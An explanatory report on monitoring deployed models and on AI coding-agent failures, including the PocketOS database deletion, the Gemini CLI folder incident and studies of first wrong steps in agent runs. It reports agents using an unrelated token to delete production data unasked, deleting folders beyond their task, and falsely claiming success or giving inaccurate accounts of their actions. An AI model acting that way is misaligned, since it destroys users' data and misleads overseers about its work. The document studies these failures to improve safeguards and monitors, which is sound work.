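Experts can sometimes establish the outcome early for a small sample, for instance by reviewing patients' charts. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines such a sample with a second model's guesses at the outcomes for everyone else. The monitor uses the guesses to estimate the deployed model's loss, which here is the share of predictions that are wrong. It then measures how far off these estimates are on the sample with known outcomes, and corrects for the error.

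Suppose the estimated loss is 0.08 over all cases. In 200 labelled cases, the true loss is 0.15 and the estimated loss is 0.09. The estimates are therefore too low by 0.06 where the monitor can check them, and

corrected loss = 0.08 + (0.15 − 0.09) = 0.14.

If the model's loss before launch was 0.08 and the tolerance is 0.02, the uncorrected figure looks normal, but the corrected one is well over the limit.

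The correction is right on average even if the second model is bad, provided the labelled cases are a random sample of current cases. The model then makes the same error, on average, on the labelled cases as on the rest, and the subtraction removes it. A lender that uses the first loans to default as its sample would overstate the loss. A hospital that establishes outcomes only for patients whom doctors tested for infection could overstate or understate it.

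If the labelled cases are a random sample, their true loss of 0.15 is a fair estimate by itself, but the combined figure is more precise. Suppose the deployed model is wrong in 30 of the 200 labelled cases. Judged by the second model's guesses, it is wrong in 18, and 16 of those are among the 30. The standard error from the 200 labels alone is 0.025. Adding guesses for another 10,000 cases lowers it to 0.020, about what the hospital would get from 330 labels alone. If the second model's guesses were unrelated to the truth, they would only add noise, so the monitor adjusts the weight it gives them as it goes along.

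Zhang and colleagues compared the combined method with the labelled test. At each step, both received one labelled case, and the combined method also received 15 unlabelled cases. In one experiment, they made photographs gradually noisier until an image classifier's average loss passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 760 and the labelled test at about step 800. A method that used no labels raised no alarm during the experiment. In another experiment, a small language model started to receive questions that were too hard for it. Its loss passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500 and the labelled test at about step 530.

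So the extra 15 cases per step cut 30 to 40 steps from a delay of 200 or more. A better second model also shortens the delay. In the language-model test, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest second model and at step 450 with the strongest.

The researchers prove that false alarms stay below a chosen limit over the whole run, whatever the shift and however poor the second model is. Most of these tests used a limit of 25%, which is loose for a hospital. A stricter limit would delay the alarms.

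### Comparing the four methods

| Method | True outcomes needed after launch | What has to hold | Limit on false alarms | Cases before an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error estimator (2024) | None | False flags don't become more common | Chosen rate over the whole run | Many; a related method gave no alarm in the image test |
| D3M (2025) | None | The link is unchanged, and disagreement tracks error | Chosen rate for each batch | 10 to 50 per check, with 25% to 99% detected |
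| *WATCH* (2025) | Yes, for the main alarm | The weights describe harmless shifts correctly | 1/c over the whole run | At least 12 when c is 100 and the bet is 1.5 − p; hundreds for mild shifts |
| Prediction-powered monitoring (2026) | A small random sample | The sample represents current cases | Chosen rate over the whole run | About 160 to 220 labelled cases after the limit is passed, and 15 times as many unlabelled |

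The numbers of cases come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. D3M looks fastest partly because it was tested on a sudden switch to new data, while prediction-powered monitoring was tested on a gradual change, averaged over everything since launch. A hospital could reasonably use D3M for early warnings and a small labelled sample to check whether the warnings are real. It would need the sample even when there are no warnings, because there are changes D3M can't detect.

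### Average error and the rare costly mistake

An alarm based on average error can measure that average accurately and still miss the errors that matter. At Michigan, 93% of hospital stays involved no sepsis, so an alert that never went off would have been correct for 93% of stays. Epic's alert was correct for about 80%. A monitor that counted every error equally would therefore have scored Epic's alert below one that never went off, even though the latter would have missed every case of sepsis.

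The power grid example from the first section shows how a new danger can stay below the tolerance. Suppose the agent gives 1% of all cases a probability of 0.995 and sends power in those cases. In another 8% of cases it wrongly withholds power, with a regret of 10 each. When the new equipment arrives, the share of unneeded transfers among the cases marked 0.995 rises from 0.5% to 10%. Each unneeded transfer has a regret of 1,000.

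| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions that are wrong | 8.005% | 8.1% |
| Average regret per case | 0.85 | 1.80 |

The error rate rises by about a tenth of a percentage point, while average regret more than doubles. With a tolerance of two points, the increase in the error rate doesn't warrant an alarm, and collecting more data would only confirm this. Engineers can instead use regret as the loss in the labelled test or in prediction-powered monitoring, as long as they scale it between 0 and 1 and choose a tolerance to match.

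Even then, the harmful errors are hard to find by random sampling. Only one case in 1,000 is now an unneeded transfer, so a random sample of 200 labelled cases has an 18% chance of containing at least one. The second model might help if it can detect these transfers, but it was probably trained on the same old records.

Engineers can also monitor each kind of case separately. The cases marked 0.995 would then have their own alarm, and a rise in their error rate from 0.5% to 10% would stand out. However, each monitor needs stronger evidence before it raises an alarm. With one monitor, waiting until the gambler's stake reaches 20 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. With 20 monitors, each stake has to reach 400 to keep the same overall limit, which takes about twice as many cases. This approach also finds a problem only if someone chose the right group to monitor beforehand.

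The decision rule identifies one group to check, the cases where the system is about to do something expensive. The grid's operators would now expect five unneeded transfers in 50, compared with one in 200 at the old rate. If they looked only afterwards, those five would already have cost 5,000. Asking the human operator to check all 50 in advance would cost 300 and provide the same evidence.

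## Coding agents that deleted data after a wrong guess

Coding agents, which are language models that run commands on a computer to complete a task, often act without waiting for a person to check their commands. Each command relies on a prediction of what it will do, and the next can follow within seconds. In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company. In an equally well-known case from July 2025, Google's Gemini CLI seemed to destroy a user's files. The files were later found, and the usual explanation of how they were lost is wrong.

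### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

Gemini CLI lets Google's Gemini models run commands on a user's computer. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who described himself as not a developer, was trying it on a Windows machine. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents to a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". The agent couldn't rename a folder it was inside, so it tried another way:

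1. `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"` was meant to create the new folder on Gupta's desktop. The two dots stand for the folder one level up.
2. `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"` was meant to move everything into it. The asterisk covers files but not subfolders, so the agent then moved the subfolders separately.

Gupta found no new folder on his desktop, and neither did the agent. Its apology stated that `mkdir` had probably "failed silently" and that the data was lost. WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) repeated an analysis that Gupta wrote with the help of AI.

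In this version, the destination folder never existed. When Windows moves a single file to a destination that doesn't exist, it uses the last part of the path as the file's new name. Suppose the source folder holds a.txt, b.txt and c.txt. The first move renames a.txt to "anuraag_xyz project". The second gives b.txt the same name and overwrites a.txt, and the third overwrites b.txt with c.txt. Each move succeeds as a rename, and only the contents of c.txt survive.

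This can happen only if the agent moves the files one at a time and Windows doesn't prompt for confirmation before overwriting. According to Microsoft's documentation, `move` prompts by default unless it runs from a batch script, a file containing a list of commands. The agent may have run its commands from a batch script, but it used a single command for all the files. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, programmers pointed out that Windows stops in that case with the error "Cannot move multiple files to a single file".

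| Command | What the popular account claims | What Windows normally does |
|---|---|---|
| `mkdir` | Fails without an error | Prints an error if it fails |
| `move *` to a missing folder | Overwrites the files one after another | Refuses if there is more than one file |
| `move` with one file to a missing folder | Renames the file | Renames the file, and asks before overwriting another |

The simplest explanation for the lack of an error is that both commands worked. Gupta later searched more thoroughly and found his files in the root of the C: drive, its top-level folder. One programmer in the discussion suggested that the agent's commands had been running from a different folder than they appeared to be. If that folder was directly below the root, the two dots referred to the root, and `mkdir` created the new folder there. This is consistent with where Gupta found the files, though he didn't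 explain in his correction how they got there.

So the agent probably mispredicted where the new folder would be. WinBuzzer blamed the lack of a read-after-write check, in which a program checks the result of each step before taking the next. But checking only whether `..\anuraag_xyz project` existed would probably have missed the error, because the two dots would have led to the same wrong place. Printing the folder's full path would have shown that it wasn't on the desktop.

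Gupta probably had a chance to stop the agent. According to Google's documentation, Gemini CLI shows the user any command that could change files and waits for approval. But reading this command wouldn't have helped him much, because its text is the same whichever folder the two dots refer to. The agent had also moved the files outside the project folder, where it repeatedly stated that it couldn't look.

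The correction spread less widely than the original reports. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* still describes the files as permanently deleted. The summary in OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), which is labelled "AI generated", still refers to irreversible data loss.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

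PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The main account of the deletion is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

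It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch (a password or key was not the one the system expected). Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. Crane doesn't explain how that was supposed to help. Databases often store their passwords with their data, so the agent may have been trying to reset both by wiping the disk.

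To delete the volume, the agent needed a token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it also gave access to everything else in the company's Railway account. The agent used the token to send one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the service instructions. It identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits that doesn't show what the volume is for. The volume held the production database, the live database that customers depended on.

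The agent later explained that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. Looking up which environments used the volume's ID would have exposed the mistake. The agent needed to do this before the deletion, because reading back the result afterward only confirms that the data is gone.

Nobody could step in because no part of the process required a person, and Railway's API deleted the volume at once. If someone had deleted it on Railway's website, the service would have scheduled the deletion for 48 hours later and offered an undo button. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that automated scripts had always relied on the API to carry out authorised requests.

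The volume's backups disappeared with it. Crane says Railway kept them on the same volume, and he quotes its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The newest copy he could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

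Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. Abdelwahab reports that the company recovered the database and that PocketOS has all its data back. Abdelwahab also says the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on Railway's website. So for over a day, Crane and his customers acted on a second wrong prediction, that three months of records were permanently lost.

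### What an agent's explanation is worth

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and presented its answer as a confession "on the record, in writing". The answer is weaker evidence than the word "confession" suggests, because a language model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible account from the text in its context. Here that text includes the session log, the user's question and the news that something has gone badly wrong. The model may have no record of what led to the action.

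Gemini's apology shows how wrong such an account can be. Gupta wrote that the agent's responses, and the later analysis by Gemini and Claude, had sent him down "a bad rabbit hole". Believing a false explanation can also cause further harm. In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* quotes Lemkin's report that the agent told him an earlier version could not be restored. He tried anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he would have given up data he could recover within minutes.

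In the Hacker News discussion, one programmer suggested writing a false log and asking a model why it took the actions in it, and predicted that the model would give reasons for things it never did. Another replied that the question can still be useful, because a model can read a long log faster than its user can and may find, for instance, that the tool never showed it an error message. The user would then check the model's answer against the log.

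Parts of the PocketOS confession could be checked against the log, including whether anyone had asked for a deletion and whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation first. The agent's deletion request is not in doubt, because Crane and Abdelwahab published the same one. But no log can confirm that the agent "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging, and the agent may not have estimated the effects at all. Futurism also cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on the model's self-diagnosis.

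The agent's confession that it violated every principle it had been given is probably too harsh. The safety rule it quotes forbids destructive commands in *git*, a tool for tracking versions of code. The request to delete cloud storage wasn't a git command, though it arguably broke the spirit of the rule. A model trying to satisfy an angry user would have had little reason to draw that distinction.

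### A model that guessed, or a service that obeyed

Crane blames both Cursor and Railway, but considers Railway's failures "arguably worse" because they were part of its design and affected every customer. He criticizes Cursor because it advertised guardrails against destructive actions and he had followed the industry's advice by using a leading model with explicit safety rules. He concludes that instructions in a prompt are advisory and that the systems the agent connects to must enforce the rules.

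His post contains no response from Cursor or Anthropic to the deletion. He quotes a Cursor employee who acknowledged "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement" in December 2025, after an agent kept running commands despite being told to run nothing. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied to Crane that what happened "1000% shouldn't be possible".

On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer, antjanlaban (2026), reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong one of two volumes through the same API call and lost production data. A Railway employee answered that the call deleted data immediately and permanently, as the documentation stated, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website.

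This case weakens Abdelwahab's argument that people, unlike agents, know the difference between production and staging. The April customer, who wrote in the first person and mentioned no agent, mixed up two volumes. Abdelwahab does accept that the token had more access than it needed and that Railway's design made this the easy choice.

Any one of several changes would have prevented most of the harm at PocketOS, so it makes little sense to look for a single true cause. If the agent had asked first, it would not have sent the request. If its token had been limited to staging, Railway should have refused the request. An undo option or a recent backup stored elsewhere would have reduced the damage to a short interruption, and the backup was partly PocketOS's own responsibility. Some of these safeguards are more reliable than others. Engineers can only estimate how often a model will guess,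 but they can test in advance whether Railway rejects a token, and the result holds for any model or tired employee using it.

Better predictions alone wouldn't correct this agent's behaviour. With the perfect beliefs that Amodei and colleagues imagine, it would not have deleted the production database, but it might well have deleted a staging volume without permission, using a token that nobody had given it for that purpose.

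### Making deletion reversible

Railway's main change after the incident was to delay deletions through the API by 48 hours, as it does for those on its website. It also delays the deletion of backups. Both changes greatly reduce the damage a wrong prediction can do, though they don't improve an agent's predictions.

Suppose that deleting the right volume saves one unit of work, and permanently deleting the wrong one does harm equal to 10,000 units. By the same formula as for the power grid, deleting is worthwhile only if the agent has more than a 99.99% chance of being right. If an undo option reduces the harm from a mistake to 50 units, the threshold falls to about 98%. An agent that is right 99% of the time would lose about 99 units per deletion on average without the undo option, but gain about 0.5 with it.

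The delay helps only if someone notices within 48 hours. Crane noticed within minutes, but a company might not miss an archive it opens once a year. Some actions also can't be undone. One programmer in the Hacker News discussion pointed out that closing a security hole doesn't bring back the information that leaked while it was open.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power and that customers had been asking for limited ones for years. Abdelwahab lists separate tokens for accounts, workspaces and projects, and adds that a project token can be confined to a single environment. These limits restrict where a token works, but Crane also wants limits on what it can do, so that a token for managing domains could never delete a disk. Even customers who followed the incident seem to have found the options unclear. In sungkhum's forum thread, *Any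 changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one of them remarked that scoped keys "would be nice".

Railway now steers agents towards a separate connection with short-lived tokens, a fixed set of tools, and access only to the projects the user selects. An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use, so Abdelwahab's claim that this connection makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. An old token left in a file would also let an agent bypass the new connection, much as the PocketOS agent bypassed the website's protections.

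Blocking particular commands has a similar gap. Some programmers configure their agents to refuse `rm`, the usual command for deleting files on Linux and Mac computers. The PocketOS agent deleted the database with `curl`, a general tool for sending web requests, so blocking `rm` would not have stopped it. Running an agent in a container, a sealed-off part of the computer, protects the user's other files but doesn't protect a remote database if the container holds a token for it.

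### Asking a person first

Crane also wants services to require confirmation for destructive actions in a way that an agent can't complete by itself. Asking the user to type the volume's name would not be enough, since an agent can type it too. A reply by text message or email would be harder to fake, provided the agent can't read those messages. Railway's own assistant holds destructive changes until a user has reviewed them. For the API, the company chose an undo period, which suits scripts that run at night when nobody is there to confirm.

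Five weeks before the PocketOS deletion, Fortune (2026) reported that users of Anthropic's Claude Code can choose which actions need their permission, and that some let the agent decide more on its own because it is faster. Anthropic had not responded to Fortune's questions when the story appeared.

Even a person who reads every command may miss the error. A Cursor user describes such a case in *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*. The agent had moved a folder and then, without being asked, tried to delete the empty original. Windows interpreted the two layers of quotation marks in the command differently from what the agent had intended, which shortened the path to `C:\`, the whole drive. An option in the command also turned off Windows' confirmation prompt. The command deleted about 200 GB of data, and the user had to reinstall Windows.

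In this case too, the agent wrote an admission in its reasoning, saying that a quotation error had deleted the root of the drive. This admission is more believable than Gemini's because the user published the exact command and the fault is visible in it, though mainly to someone who already knows to look. In another thread on Cursor's forum, *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, one participant observed that reviewing such a command helps only if the reader can work out exactly how Windows will expand it, which nobody does in the middle of a task. A more useful approval request would show the full path, the number of files and the amount of data that the expanded command would delete. A user who expected to remove one empty folder could then see that 200 GB was about to be deleted and refuse, even without understanding quotation marks.

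## Finding the first wrong step in a long agent run

The request that deleted PocketOS's database did its damage at once, so nobody had to search for the step that caused it. Most agent failures are harder to trace. A run can contain hundreds of steps, each with some reasoning, a command and the computer's reply, and an early mistake may have no visible effect until near the end. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a traditional program stops with an error at the point of failure, whereas an agent can carry on to a wrong or unsafe result. In 2026, several groups of researchers read agents' records step by step to find where failures begin.

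### What makes a step decisive

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failed run into a success. The test assumes that the steps before the error stay the same, a correct action replaces the error, and every later action is also correct. If several errors meet the test, the earliest counts as decisive. Taken literally, the test is too broad, because it would also include an error that the agent corrected two steps later. Annotators therefore have to judge which mistake mattered. Three experts spent about 84 hours on 184 failures and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

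Later studies define the wrong step in different ways. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) have annotators read the whole run before marking the error that determined the failure, even if it wasn't the first. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) look for the first mistake and judge each step only on the evidence the agent had at the time. The step must also change something, not just read a file, and must lead away from any path that could still solve the task. They can't mean this last condition strictly, because 343 of their runs succeeded despite a flagged mistake.

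Judging a step by the evidence available at the time separates bad decisions from bad luck. In the power grid example, an agent with an accurate prediction of 0.995 is right to send power, but one transfer in 200 will still go to a region that didn't need it, and in hindsight that transfer has a regret of 1,000. An engineer who labelled the transfer an error and trained the agent to avoid similar ones would make the agent worse. The same standard also suits a monitor, because it has to judge a step before anyone knows how the run will end.

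Researchers measure agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Rahman and colleagues report 0.77 on whether a run contains a mistake and 0.73 on which step contains it. Zhao and colleagues report 0.83 on causes and at least 0.94 on timing. In their study, a language model drafted the labels and both annotators checked the same draft, so the higher figures don't show that hindsight is more reliable.

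### Seven steps in

Zhao and colleagues studied agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent completes by typing commands. Automatic tests score each task at the end. They combined seven language models with three agent programs, which pass commands and replies between the model and the computer. Of 1,794 complete runs, 1,184 failed.

In the failed runs, the decisive error came at a median of step 7, and the median run lasted 27 steps. The median for the last chance of recovery, meaning the point after which the agent never recovered, was about step 12, though recovery may still have been possible later. The first visible sign of trouble, if there was one, came at a median of about step 16. Within individual runs, the median gap between the error and the last chance was one step, even though the two medians are about five steps apart. There was no gap in 39% of runs, and the gap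 was more than ten steps in 20%.

In one run, an agent using GPT-5 had to work inside a repository, a folder whose history *git* tracks. At step 2, it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing, as it would after a successful move, so the agent carried on and built a website in the wrong folder. The first error message came at step 23, when *git* reported that the folder wasn't a repository. Zhao and colleagues describe the move as a silent failure, but the command as published may have worked. If its search found no repository, it would have moved the agent to the folder it was already in. Printing the folder's full path would have exposed the mistake at step 3, as it would have for Gemini CLI.

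The study sorts the decisive errors by cause:

| Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Acted on an unverified assumption | 30.7% |
| Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Misread a command's output | 4.4% |
| Continued despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Acted before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Lacked knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% |
| Had a sound plan but carried it out badly | 8.8% |
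| External obstacle or other | 9.4% |

Zhao and colleagues call the first five causes epistemic, meaning that the agent had the information it needed, or could have got it, but misused it. These causes account for 57.9% of failures. In one example, an agent had to create a shared folder. It ran a command to create the folder and, only if that worked, add a group of users with `sudo`, a program that grants administrator rights. The command returned an error because `sudo` wasn't installed. The agent concluded that it wasn't allowed to create the folder and eventually created one somewhere else. But the command would have tried to run `sudo` only after creating the folder, so the error was evidence that the first part had worked.

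Most of these models date from 2025, and the agents solved 19% to 45% of the tasks, depending on the combination. Newer agents solve about 80% of a later version of the benchmark, so the overall failure rate is out of date, and the causes of failure may have changed too.

### A monitor that reads along

To test whether a monitor could catch such failures in time, Zhao and colleagues showed a separate language model the opening part of each of 600 runs, half of them failures, and asked whether the run was already past recovery. The monitor caught 18.2% of the failures when it had only the task's name and 28.8% when it had the task's requirements. The improvement was largest where the agent had ignored a requirement, from 3% to 22%, because a monitor can't recognise that a requirement has been ignored if it hasn't seen the requirement. Unlike the statistical alarms for hospital models, which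 needed true outcomes, this monitor needed a clear statement of what the outcome should be.

The monitor's alarms were right 82% of the time, but they usually came too late, with only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures flagged before the last chance of recovery. An engineer could use it to stop hopeless runs and save computing time, but it would seldom rescue the task.

Stopping hopeless runs would still be worthwhile, because 82% of the failing agents kept working for some time after they could no longer recover. In 26% of failed runs, the agent eventually claimed success and backed the claim with false evidence, so an agent's final message is weak evidence that it completed the task. These false claims nearly always began at or after the point of no recovery, which means they were usually a result of the failure rather than its cause.

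### Failures that end on a correct step

Rahman and colleagues collected 2,518 runs in which agents tried to fix software, complete terminal tasks or analyse biological data. They call a failed run silent if its last step is labelled correct. About 84% of the failed runs in software and terminal tasks were silent.

This definition of a silent failure is looser than the one used for the power grid, since an error message may have appeared earlier in the run. It also depends on the annotators' labels. In about 43% of failed runs, the annotators found no wrong step, and the failure seems to have built up gradually. These runs automatically count as silent because their last step is labeled "correct". A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that about 70% of the other failures were also silent, so the finding still holds without these runs, though the percentage is lower.

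An agent is more likely to make a mistake right after another mistake. In terminal tasks, 5.3% of steps were wrong after a correct step and 58.1% after a wrong one. In software tasks, the figures were 3.0% and 40.4%. Some of this difference may arise because agents make many mistakes on hard tasks, whether or not one mistake causes the next.

Noticing the first mistake made little difference to whether agents succeeded. On terminal tasks, they succeeded in 18% of the runs where they noticed it and 16% of those where they didn't. On software tasks, the figure was 76% either way. Rahman and colleagues attribute the higher success rate on software tasks to feedback from tests, which show the agent when something is wrong and whether its repair worked.

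Zhao and colleagues report that the agent responded to an error signal in time in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed ones, which seems to show the opposite. But they counted whether the agent acted on the signal, which takes more than noticing it. The comparison also favours successful runs, because the agent could respond at any point in them. A failed run counted only if the agent responded before its last chance, and the first visible sign often came later than that.

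A passing score can hide harmful actions as well as luck. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The automatic tests still scored the run as solved. Language models that reviewed the records flagged an irreversible, destructive action in 3 to 14 of the solved runs, depending on the model.

### Choosing among finished runs

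General-purpose language models are poor at finding the first mistake. The best of the six that Rahman and colleagues tested found the exact step in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. Counting any answer within three steps of the mistake as correct raised the best scores to about 49% and 54%.

The researchers then trained a much smaller model, called Scout, to label every step of a run. For runs that contain mistakes, the training reward multiplies the share of correct steps that Scout labels as correct by the share of wrong steps that it labels as wrong. A model that labels every step as correct, and so misses every mistake, scores 0, whereas averaging the two shares would give it 0.5. In a run with 27 correct steps and 3 wrong ones, a model that finds two of the mistakes and wrongly flags three correct steps scores 24/27 × 2/3, or about 0.59. The full reward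 also includes credit for judging correctly whether the run contains a mistake.

Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the larger models in software and terminal tasks. It could also locate them in biology tasks, which were not in its training data. To improve reliability, the researchers had agents attempt each task several times and kept the run that Scout scored highest. On 89 terminal tasks with five runs each, this raised the success rate from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the run. The gains were smaller for software (75.6% to 78.0%) and biology (50.1% to 53.2%).

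This method discards bad runs but doesn't prevent mistakes. If an agent deletes a live database in one of five attempts, choosing another attempt doesn't restore the database. The method therefore suits work in a sealed copy of a system, where a failed attempt wastes only computing time. Using Scout to interrupt an agent mid-run is a natural next step, but the researchers discuss it only as a possibility.

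### Eight weeks with one assistant

Benchmark tasks come with tests that eventually reveal a failure, but a system in daily use may have none. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner summaries and analyses. Over eight weeks, it had 22 failures during which every automatic indicator looked normal. They stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days.

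In one incident, a malformed character broke a request to a language model. A logging mistake then put the resulting error messages into the next model's input, where research notes belonged. That model wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at the AI company Hugging Face, and the system delivered it as a routine report. The most important fix was to send log messages to a separate channel.

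In the 60-day incident, a backup was failing because the operating system blocked access to the disk. It also blocked the tools used to investigate, so they returned nothing, and this was recorded as normal. As with the agent that couldn't find its repository, empty output had two possible meanings, and the harmless one was assumed.

The assistant had 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and 827 further checks on its rules and configuration. Wu reviewed 15 incidents to see how well the further checks had worked. They would not have fully caught any of the incidents in advance, but would have given partial warning of two. With the checks added since, they would block 13 of the 15 from happening again. That last figure is Wu's assessment, not a count of repeat failures the checks stopped.

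The zero is partly a result of the method, because the list includes only silent incidents, and an incident that the checks caught in time would not have been silent. The same is true of the unit tests. A more informative result is that 12 of the 15 incidents involved a kind of problem nobody had thought to check for. In addition, 67 of the checks had run empty code for months and passed every time. Someone discovered this only after deliberately breaking the system to test a new check, which still passed.

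People discovered about 70% of the incidents by reading the assistant's output and noticing something odd, such as a summary that seemed shallow or a report that hadn't arrived. Wu now sets aside 30 minutes a week to read the output.

The record covers one system on one computer. Wu built the system with Claude's help, and the two also classified the incidents, without independent annotators, and wrote the paper. Wu doesn't expect the frequencies to hold elsewhere and suggests that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive owner. The record omits undiscovered incidents, so some failures may have gone unnoticed for more than 60 days. The kinds of failure are more likely than the frequencies to occur in other systems. Engineers already know lost error messages and forgotten deployment steps from older software. Invented news is a risk mainly where a language model writes up data that nobody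 has checked.

### Right about the facts, wrong about the action

Many of these failures began with a false belief, such as the agent's belief that it was in the right folder. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested how often false beliefs explain an agent's failures. The study looked at seventeen fast systems that choose an agent's next action from a list in a single pass, without writing out any reasoning. For comparison, it included GPT-6.1, which reasons before it answers.

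The researchers froze 19,663 situations from text games, customer service, coding and other agent tasks. In each, they asked a system for the next action and, separately, a few factual questions, such as whether the last action had succeeded or what the agent was holding. No answer was visible to the system when it answered another question. These are the rounded results for JEV, a commercial model, per 1,000 situations:

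| | Right action | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| All facts right | 660 | 173 |
| At least one fact wrong | 104 | 64 |

73% of JEV's wrong actions came in situations where it had answered every factual question correctly. For the six most accurate systems, including GPT-6.1, the share was between 73% and 85%. It was under half for four of the seventeen fast systems, and three of those four rarely chose the right action.

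A high share is partly expected, because a system that usually gets the facts right will make most of its errors when it has them right. JEV still did worse when it misread a situation, choosing wrongly 38% of the time after getting at least one fact wrong, compared with 21% after getting every fact right. But if it had read everything correctly and kept the 21% error rate, its errors would have fallen only from 237 to about 208 per 1,000. A direct test gave a similar result. When the researchers supplied the correct facts in 2,783 of the situations, JEV's accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.6%, and most other systems gained between 3 and 7 percentage points.

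The questions may have missed a fact that the decision required, so Li and colleagues built 1,200 situations in which the facts they asked about fully determined the action. Each situation had a list of four rules, and the system had to apply the first one whose condition held. JEV identified the relevant facts almost perfectly and always chose correctly when given only those facts, but it chose correctly only 79% of the time when given the full record of events. It often skipped a rule that applied and used a later one, or acted on a true fact that had nothing to do with the rules.

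Adding JEV's own answers to the record raised its accuracy to 97%. Using those answers in ordinary code that applied the rules raised it to 99.6%. This works only where someone can write the rules down. In a simulated household, where an agent must find, clean and move objects, giving JEV a list of relevant facts added 5 points to its accuracy, while telling it the next sub-goal added 16.

The headline share also overstates the problem in some cases. The researchers calculated how much each wrong action set the agent back in the three simulated worlds. In two of them, most errors added at most one step. In a cooking game, 20% of errors after a misread fact made the task impossible to finish, compared with 6% of errors after correct reading. Misreadings were therefore more harmful, though rarer. Some actions marked wrong were as good as the official answer. For GPT-6.1, these made up 34% to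 96% of the supposed errors after correct reading, depending on the world.

Agents on long tasks can also identify a problem and still respond badly to it. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four language models manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks, with hidden problems such as a congested port or a failing supplier. The models named 84% to 88% of the problems, usually within a week, but two of the four did worse overall than a simple ordering rule that ignored every warning sign. Those two had named the problems slightly faster than the others, but some of their responses cost more than the losses they prevented.

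### Whether the studies conflict

Zhao and colleagues trace 57.9% of failures to epistemic errors, while Li and colleagues find that most wrong actions follow a correct reading of the situation. Both can be true, because "epistemic" covers more than false beliefs. Only unverified assumptions and misread outputs, which together account for 35% of failures, are clearly wrong beliefs about the situation. An agent that ignores a requirement may still be able to state it when asked, and Li and colleagues would count that as correct reading. The two groups also count different things. Zhao and colleagues pick one fatal error from each failed run, whereas Li and colleagues count every wrong choice in isolated situations, including many that waste only one step.

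Rahman and colleagues, who also studied whole runs, likewise place the median first mistake in terminal tasks at about step 7. But both studies took many of their terminal runs from the same published collection, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two separate samples would give.

Most wrong actions may still involve a wrong prediction, because a prediction can also be about what an action will do, and Li and colleagues asked mainly about the present and the past. A model that correctly reports a congested port may still misjudge how long the congestion will last. In *STOCKTAKE*, the reference policy that set the top score used the true probabilities of such events, while the models had only a description in words. Better forecasts might therefore fix some of what looks like a failure to act.

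The situations with four rules are the clearest evidence that better predictions aren't always enough. These situations required no forecast, and JEV had the facts and the rules but still chose wrongly. Amodei and colleagues' distinction between a wrong prediction and a wrong objective doesn't cover this error, which lies in the step between prediction and objective.

None of these studies paused an agent just before its decisive error to ask what it believed. At PocketOS, the question would have been which environments used the volume. An answer of "only staging" would have shown that the agent needed better information. Better information would not have saved the database if the agent had answered "production" and deleted the volume anyway.
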